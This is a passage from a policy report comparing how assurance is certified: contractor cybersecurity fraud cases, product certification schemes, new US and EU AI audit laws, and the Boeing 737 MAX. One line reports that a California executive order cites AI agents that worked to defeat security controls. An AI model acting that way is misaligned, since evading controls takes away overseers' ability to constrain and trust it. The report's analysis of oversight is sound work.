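| Johnson Controls | $5 million, November 2026 | Poor documentation and weak control over access | Two whistleblowers |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | A score of 104 that should have been −142 (admitted) | Whistleblower |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million, September 2026 | One network fell short of the standard | Former employee |
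| Aero Turbine and its owner | $1.75 million, July 2025 | Failure to meet an Air Force contract's requirements | The companies' own disclosure |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | A score of 98 for a "fictitious" computer system | Two former security staff |
| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | Missing controls on two Navy contracts | Government assessment |

Health Net and Centene denied the allegations, according to Alston & Bird. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* reports that a campus laboratory allegedly ran no antivirus tools until December 2021 while doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon.

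Illumina's case is the closest to a statement about M because it concerned the security of a product the company sold. Illumina allegedly misstated compliance with ISO and NIST standards, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The whistleblower sued although no data breach had occurred, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*.

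Whistleblowers started most of these cases. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department began pursuing such cases as a group in 2021, 11 of them initiated by whistleblowers. Johnson Controls settled days later, which would bring the count to 12 of 18. The whistleblowers typically had some responsibility for security or computing at the company they sued. ILC's former security director said he had first raised his concerns internally and that the company fired him for it. He received $2.35 million from the main settlement, and ILC appears to have paid $180,000 to resolve the dismissal claim.

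Outside consultants had often found the problems earlier. ILC's consultants allegedly identified dozens of missing controls in 2018 and again in 2024. But consultants report to the company that hires them, so MORSECORP's customer continued to see a score of 104 for eleven months after the company learned its score was −142.

LOGZONE gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in a spot check in February 2024. Some of the gap could in principle reflect a decline in the company's security between the two assessments, although the government alleged failures from May 2021 onwards.

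Cybersecurity recoveries under the Act were just over $52 million in fiscal 2025, according to Shumaker, which is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion total. ILC paid roughly twice the government's estimated loss. If a company gains about as much from a false statement as the government loses, paying back double removes the expected profit only when the chance of being caught is at least one in two. Legal costs and lost contracts add to the deterrent, but nobody knows how many false scores are still in the database.

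Aero Turbine and its owner got better terms by coming forward, reportedly paying about 1.5 times the loss. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* credits both with significant cooperation.

### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessors

The Pentagon had planned to replace many of these self-assessed scores with outside assessments through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. The programme has been delayed repeatedly since 2020, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Wider use of outside assessors was due on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that in September the Pentagon sent a further memo telling contracting officers to remove the requirement from solicitations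 and existing contracts.

Cost was the main reason. The Pentagon cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessor, and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself. On those figures, self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also argued that compliance is only a "point in time check" and "doesn't equal security". The same objection applies to self-assessment, which the Pentagon kept.

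Contractors remain liable for false scores during the suspension, as Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) points out. But with fewer outside assessments, the government depends even more on employees willing to sue.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer starts with a security target, a document that identifies the exact product and version, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings and its claimed security functions. For common types of product, a government or user group may have written a template, called a protection profile, which stops developers from choosing easy claims.

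An accredited laboratory, which the developer usually pays, then examines the design documents, repeats some of the developer's tests and tries to break the product. A national authority reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise each other's certificates, at least at the lower levels of scrutiny. An evaluation can take several months to well over a year.

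Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means evaluators saw more of the design and tested it more rigorously, using formal mathematical methods at the top of the scale. The product's security functions and the threats it faces depend on the security target, so a higher level doesn't mean more functions or tougher threats. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate was accurate, but a company could learn little from it about whether the system was safe to connect to the internet. The United States has since largely stopped using the levels for commercial products and requires conformity with detailed protection profiles instead.

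Even evaluation at a high assurance level can miss a basic flaw. In 2017 researchers, mainly at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that a software library on chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys. They found the weakness by studying the keys, without access to Infineon's designs. An attacker who had only the public half of a key could work out the secret half with far less computation than should have been needed. Some of the affected chips had certificates at EAL5 or above. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

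### FIPS 140-3 and the cost of a patch

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. The developer defines the module's boundary and lists everything inside it. An accredited laboratory tests the module against one of four security levels, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews the results and issues the validation. US agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, and officials treat data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted.

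Laboratory testing takes months, and the wait for government review has often pushed the total beyond a year. A validation normally lasts five years but applies only to the tested version. If the developer fixes a bug inside the boundary, the repaired module needs at least a review of the change. Small changes and urgent security fixes have shorter routes. Until the review is finished, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a repaired one without a validation. Common Criteria similarly lets the authority extend a certificate to cover minor changes but requires a new evaluation for major ones.

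Developers therefore keep the boundary small by putting the cryptography in a separate module that seldom changes, so that they can update the rest of the product freely. The disadvantage became obvious in 2014 with Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The faulty code was outside the boundary of OpenSSL's validated module, so the module's validation was still correct.

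### SOC 2 reports

Companies that buy cloud software usually ask for a SOC 2 report. The seller's managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the seller may add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. An independent accountant, rather than a government reviewer or a laboratory, tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, whereas a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

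A SOC 2 report contains an opinion from an accountant, who can qualify it, though sellers often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified". The report also lists the tests and any controls that failed. A website badge doesn't show this list, and readers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see it.

A patch doesn't invalidate a SOC 2 report. Suppose M's developer requires a safety test before every weekly update. The accountant might sample 20 of the year's updates and check for a record that staff ran the test and someone approved the result. A hospital can learn from this whether the developer kept to its routine, but an accountant isn't specially qualified to judge whether the test would catch a dangerous model. The developer chooses its own controls, so a weak test can pass as easily as under ISO/IEC 42001. The report also relies on the accountant's willingness to question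 the records, which depends partly on who pays the accountant.

### Which model suits M

If M's developer put its safeguards through a process like FIPS 140-3, a hospital would learn a good deal about M 1.0. But testing and review would take a year, and customers would have stopped using that version long before the certificate was issued. The developer might even delay a better filter to keep its certificate, and that delay would make M less safe.

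A declaration modelled on the federal form would keep up with new versions. The chief executive could attest that the company runs the 100 attempts on every version and withholds any that blocks fewer than 95. The statement would bind the company for M 1.1 and later versions until it gave notice. But the hospital would have to trust that the company was doing what the statement said. A digital signature on each update could show which version the developer had shipped, but not whether the executive's statement about testing was true.

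Laboratory certification makes more sense for the parts of M's system that change slowly, such as the hardware that protects the weights or the software that keeps tamper-evident logs. The filter and the model need something faster, probably a standing declaration with unannounced checks. Heartbleed is a warning against trusting the rest of a system because one part is certified, so the certificate for the weight store would need a prominent notice that nobody had certified M's answers.

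False declarations about M would be hard to detect from outside. If the developer reported 97 blocked attempts when the true number was 60, its test team would know first. The False Claims Act would give them a financial reason to speak only if the false statement were tied to federal money, such as through a sale of M to an agency. A false assurance to a private hospital would not normally qualify. An outside tester might also discover the true number, but the MORSECORP case suggests that discovery isn't enough when the tester's contract allows it to tell only the developer. Requiring the developer to correct the published figure within days, and allowing the tester to notify the regulator if the developer doesn't, would solve this problem with little added burden.

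## The outside auditor's signature

An outside auditor's signature means something different under Illinois law, California law and a bill in Congress. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's signed report. California has chosen to regulate the auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The bill in Congress would add a second kind of outsider, who would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

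### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, and that the audit is its most notable addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit has "no analog in California or New York law", so the RAISE Act won't require one when it takes effect in January.

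The duty falls on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the law, which requires a developer to:

- publish a frontier AI framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, security and internal use, and comply with it
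- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk

The ban on misleading statements makes the audit more than a check of paperwork. If M's developer has told the public that M poses little biological risk, the auditor has to form some view of how dangerous M is to decide whether that was misleading. Other duties are outside the audit because they appear elsewhere in the law. For example, a developer could miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident without breaching Section 10, unless it had promised in its own framework to meet that deadline.

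The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. So the auditor could read the log of the 100 attempts on M under those conditions. The law doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to question the test team or rerun the attempts. The developer could still allow both, and the auditor could refuse to sign without them, though neither is required to do so.

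The report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also list the audit staff, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. The last required item is "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit". California's vetoed bill SB 1047 had a very similar clause.

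The lead auditor certifies the results, good or bad. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to withhold any version of M that blocks fewer than 95 of the 100 attempts. Version 1.2 blocks 94, and an executive releases it anyway. The auditor has to decide whether this was a material deviation and whether the developer still substantially complied. The law defines neither phrase, so two competent auditors could sign opposite conclusions about the same release.

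Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The developer writes the summary itself and decides what to redact to protect things such as trade secrets and public safety, but it must generally explain what kind of material it removed and why. The emergency agency and the attorney general also get only a redacted copy, even if they ask for the full report. A hospital reading about M would know who signed the report, but the signature would cover passages that neither the hospital nor the state had seen.

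A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. But Section 10 sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may arrive well after January 2028.

### What a California auditor certifies

California's AB 1405 applies to auditors of AI systems of any size. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether M's developer follows its SB 53 framework would count, but a test of M's chemistry knowledge done without reference to any state law probably would not.

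From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An applicant must list the laws it audits against, describe its procedures and state the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Registration requires no examination or minimum qualification, but auditors must assign competent staff and follow rules on independence. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Some customers will surely mistake it for one anyway, because auditors must display their registration numbers in all advertising for covered audits.

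The auditor must give the client a report on the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, any remedies the auditor considers reasonable, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. The auditor then signs and dates a statement that the audit "was conducted in accordance with the requirements of this chapter". This improves on the 2025 draft, which required the auditor to state only that the audit was completed. By signing the new statement, the auditor attests that it used competent staff, followed recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and disclosed the audit's limits.

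In California, the signed statement concerns the auditor's own conduct, whereas in Illinois the auditor signs for findings about the developer. The California statement is a declaration in ISO/IEC's terms, because the auditor is vouching for its own work. If an auditor followed every rule but mistakenly reported that M's developer had kept to its framework, the California statement would be true, but in Illinois the lead auditor would have certified a false result.

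The two laws also differ on who signs. Illinois requires the signature of the lead auditor, who is presumably an individual. California defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so the signature may be a firm's. Licensed accountants may use their profession's report format if it covers the same subjects, which could give readers a conventional opinion on the client's controls.

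California does better than Illinois on disclosing what an audit missed, because the report must have a limitations section covering anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This matters because AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, so they see only what the client agrees to show them. An Illinois auditor only has to describe the method and the information reviewed, so readers must work out the gaps. A law that required both the Illinois signature and the California limitations section would be more useful than either law.

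### California's verification organisations

SB 813, which Newsom signed with AB 1405, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors. California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing AI risk. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), applicants must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. IVOs report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and funding.

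Early versions of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certification from models that fell short, which would have given developers some protection in court. The final law has no certificate for models. A hospital can tell from a designation that the state considers an auditor competent, as with accreditation, but the law disclaims any state endorsement of M. It also doesn't prescribe a form for an IVO's assessment of a model or require anyone to sign one. An IVO that carried out a covered audit would have to sign the same statement as any other registered auditor.

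On 18 September, nine days after signing both bills, Newsom ordered agencies to implement them faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat security controls. It moves the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

Accounts differ on the registry deadline. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must finish the main work by 1 December 2027, while Mondaq gives that date in one passage and 1 May in another. December seems more likely, since May is the deadline for the IVO criteria. Either way, the ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029, because the statute sets that date.

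The order also asked for recommendations, by 16 November, on tougher rules. The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on advice from outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It proposes making outside verification compulsory. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and verifiers would test models during training and development as well as after release. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no right to unredacted findings.

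The proposals need legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Compliance and acceptable risk in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

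The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate checks. The first is an annual compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, including the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit". The auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own framework. The bill also bans false statements in the reports that developers publish with new models, but the audit would not cover that ban.

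The bill gives the auditor more access than Illinois does. The auditor could see records and systems and speak to staff, so an auditor who doubted the figure of 97 would have a good case for rerunning the attempts on M.

The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuing assessment. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Its lead assessor would sign each report, which would go to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not edit it first. The IVO would also examine the risks from models the developer uses internally.

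The IVO is meant to catch a weak framework that a compliance auditor would pass, because it must judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This definition is difficult for a signer to apply. Suppose an IVO estimates that M has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, an expected loss of 100 lives, and that M's use in medicine will save 1,000 lives. On a simple reading, M passes. It would still pass if the developer removed safeguards and doubled the risk, because the expected loss would be 200 lives, still fewer than the 1,000 saved. The definition therefore allows more danger from more useful models, and it gives no weight to whether the people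 at risk are the ones who benefit. An IVO would also need to forecast M's benefits, and expertise in biological weapons or computer security is little preparation for that.

The Commerce Department could narrow this judgement through its rules. The bill gives the department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for IVO assessments. The IVO duty would start a year after the department first licensed an IVO with the capacity to take a client, so a slow start to licensing would delay the whole second tier.

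| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Bill | Bill |
| Must the developer hire one? | Yes, yearly | No | Yes, yearly | Yes; a report at least every six months |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10? | Are its controls and processes adequate for a given state law? | Did it substantially comply with its framework? | Are its safeguards adequate for acceptable risk? |
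| Access the text grants | Materials | None | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems |
| Must the report list the audit's limits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the signer signs | A certification of the results | A statement that the audit followed the statute | A certification of the results | The assessment report |

While the bill is pending, the federal government has the voluntary accord that six company heads signed with President Trump in September. The companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company can therefore meet the pledge by working only with an evaluator, who need not judge whether the company kept its promises.

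Illinois auditors mainly check what a developer did, so they could report full compliance even if nobody had tested the model independently. A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Anthropic supports the bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version.

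### When EU law requires a notified body

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception to self-assessment under the EU AI Act. A developer may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the official standards, and even then it may choose a notified body instead. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

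Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body examines the developer's quality management system, then the technical documentation for the particular product. It gets full access to the data used to train and test the system, can demand more evidence, and must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it. It can see the trained model only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

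If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for biometric systems and renewable after reassessment. It then periodically audits the developer's quality system and must approve any changes that could affect compliance. The developer still signs the declaration of conformity. The notified body's certificate is the closest thing in these AI laws to certification in the full ISO/IEC sense.

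National authorities designate notified bodies, and the European Commission lists them in a public database called NANDO. If the official standards are still missing in December 2027, a company that makes face-recognition software will need a notified body's certificate to lawfully put a new system on the market.

M itself will never need a notified body, because the procedure does not apply to general-purpose models. But the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators. There are exceptions for models similar to others already shown to be safe, and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator after searching for one.

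### New York City's early audit law

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is arithmetic. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it could be sued for discrimination.

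For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that posted no audit might have no such tool, believe its tool is exempt, or be ignoring the law.

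Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Those tools may have been that fair, but the audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it, and publish nothing.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to file complaints through the city's telephone helpline went to the wrong place.

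Illinois has avoided the worst of these faults. Revenue and computing power determine who needs an audit, and the few companies above both thresholds are well known. They must also file disclosure statements from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, so a missing audit should be easy to notice. But Illinois developers have one kind of discretion that New York employers lacked, because each writes the framework it is audited against. The state will also need experts who can recognise a poor audit of M from a redacted copy, which is harder than checking whether a company has posted a report.

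### Auditing without settled standards

TechNet complained during the Illinois debate that auditors would be making subjective determinations, and the complaint reflects a real gap. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but no comparable rules specify how many attempts on M are enough, or what internal controls a frontier developer should have. California's law allows for the possibility that standards are missing, since auditors there must follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

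Supporters of the Illinois law argue mainly that safeguards are urgent, which doesn't settle what an auditor should check. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

Much of the Illinois audit needs no technical standard. An auditor can check whether the developer published its framework, sent its summaries to the state and withheld versions of M that fell below its own threshold. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for the required assessment of internal controls, and the biggest for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, who would have to judge whether safeguards are adequate. That is presumably why the bill has the Commerce Department write minimum requirements first. California's SB 813 similarly requires working groups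 that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

Standards may also develop from the audits themselves. Germany's boiler inspectors worked for years before the country had uniform rules for testing materials. Illinois auditors will have to disclose their methods, so others can copy or criticise them. But when a boiler exploded soon after an inspection, everyone could see that the inspector had missed something. If an auditor wrongly approves M's safeguards, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, and other auditors could adopt the same poor method in the meantime.

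The industry is divided. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills, as Ya Libnan reports, though OpenAI did so only after changing its position. Those laws don't require either company to hire an auditor, so endorsing them was easy. OpenAI has also supported the FRONTIER Act's audits, and Anthropic has supported the Massachusetts bill. Support for compulsory checks like these is better evidence that some large developers think outsiders can already do useful work.

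## Aviation: sign-off delegated to the manufacturer's own staff

For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, has relied on some of the manufacturers' employees to sign on its behalf. It does so because the people who know an aircraft best work for the company that builds it. Any regulator of M would have the same problem. The arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

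### Three certificates

View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains the three approvals an airliner needs.

| Certificate | What it covers | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design complies with regulations | The FAA, largely on the basis of findings by delegated company staff |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft to that design | The FAA |
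| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate | An FAA inspector or a delegated employee |

The manufacturer must show that its design complies and give the FAA a statement certifying that it does (a declaration, in ISO/IEC's terms). The FAA must then find that the design complies, but it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's own staff.

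A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The 737 MAX received an amended certificate on 8 March 2017, as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing (2026) announced that the FAA had granted another in August 2026 for the 737-7, a smaller version. Amendments save much repeated work, but they give manufacturers a reason to present a new function as a small change to an old one.

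### Employees who sign for the regulator

The FAA at first delegated work mainly to individuals, such as designated engineering representatives, who are company employees or consultants authorised to approve technical data. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company and a unit inside that company makes the findings. This reduced the FAA's role in choosing the people who signed.

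During the MAX's certification, Boeing used the term "authorized representatives" for the members of its unit. Boeing employed and paid them, but they legally acted for the FAA. They were therefore first parties whose signatures had a regulator's authority.

The best argument for delegation is the FAA's small staff. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing, according to View from the Wing. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation doesn't fully explain that record, but it was clearly compatible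 with very safe flying.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical for itself. But it relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The manufacturer's description of a system could therefore influence how closely the FAA examined it.

### How severity sets the evidence for software

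DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, sets out the evidence aviation authorities expect for aircraft software. Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
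| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, or possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. At level C, one test with both conditions true might run every statement. Level A requires at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other stays true. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must also check much of the work. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, which is sensible given how long testing for one would take by Butler and Finelli's calculations.

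DO-178C assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Machine-learning components fit this assumption poorly. Nobody writes a requirement for each weight in a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The program that runs the network may have so few branches that a handful of images exercises all of its code, but testing it on those images shows almost nothing about how the network performs in fog. The network's behavior also depends heavily on its training images, which DO-178C has no objectives for judging.

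The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most to fill this gap. Its 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", which includes checks that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate and that the trained model works on new data. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, provided the systems stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications and took comments until February 2026.

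In its 2024 AI roadmap, the FAA also separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. American and European standards bodies have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983. These efforts focus on components with a narrow job, such as finding a runway. They offer little help with a general-purpose model like M, whose developer can't list everything users will ask it to do.

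### How Boeing described MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

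In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. But FAA staff could have known the name without understanding the system. An international review by aviation authorities found that separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about MCAS, and that technical staff could not have learned about its inputs or the limits of its power from the certification documents.

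Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra pilot training. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more.

Boeing also rated the severity of an unintended MCAS activation too low. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated it "major", two classes below catastrophic. This rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". A higher rating would have made it much harder for Boeing to justify relying on one sensor.

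In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

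### What the FAA did not know

The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as approval neared, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but later handed final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

Boeing's delegated staff knew about several of the problems:

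| What authorized representatives knew | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least four knew that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor |
| In 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and nobody told the FAA |
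| In 2017, one learned that a warning of disagreement between the sensors didn't work on most aircraft | The representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020 |

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that in some of these cases the representatives broke no rule, because they were not required to pass the information on. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without the working alert (last row). The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so the airworthiness certificates for those aircraft were not fully accurate.

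The FAA also failed to share information internally. Courthouse News reports that its flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but its certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The office overseeing Boeing had 42 employees to supervise about 1,500 representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

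On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157. The software responded to the readings as its designers intended. Its requirements were unsafe, so better evidence that the code met them would not have helped.

### What the investigators concluded

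The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The process still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House report goes further, concluding that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system fundamentally flawed. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not make its members independent enough. Dowling (2021) reports in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* that the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

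In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787 from lightning, so returning every decision to government officials would not have removed the pressure.

### The criminal cases

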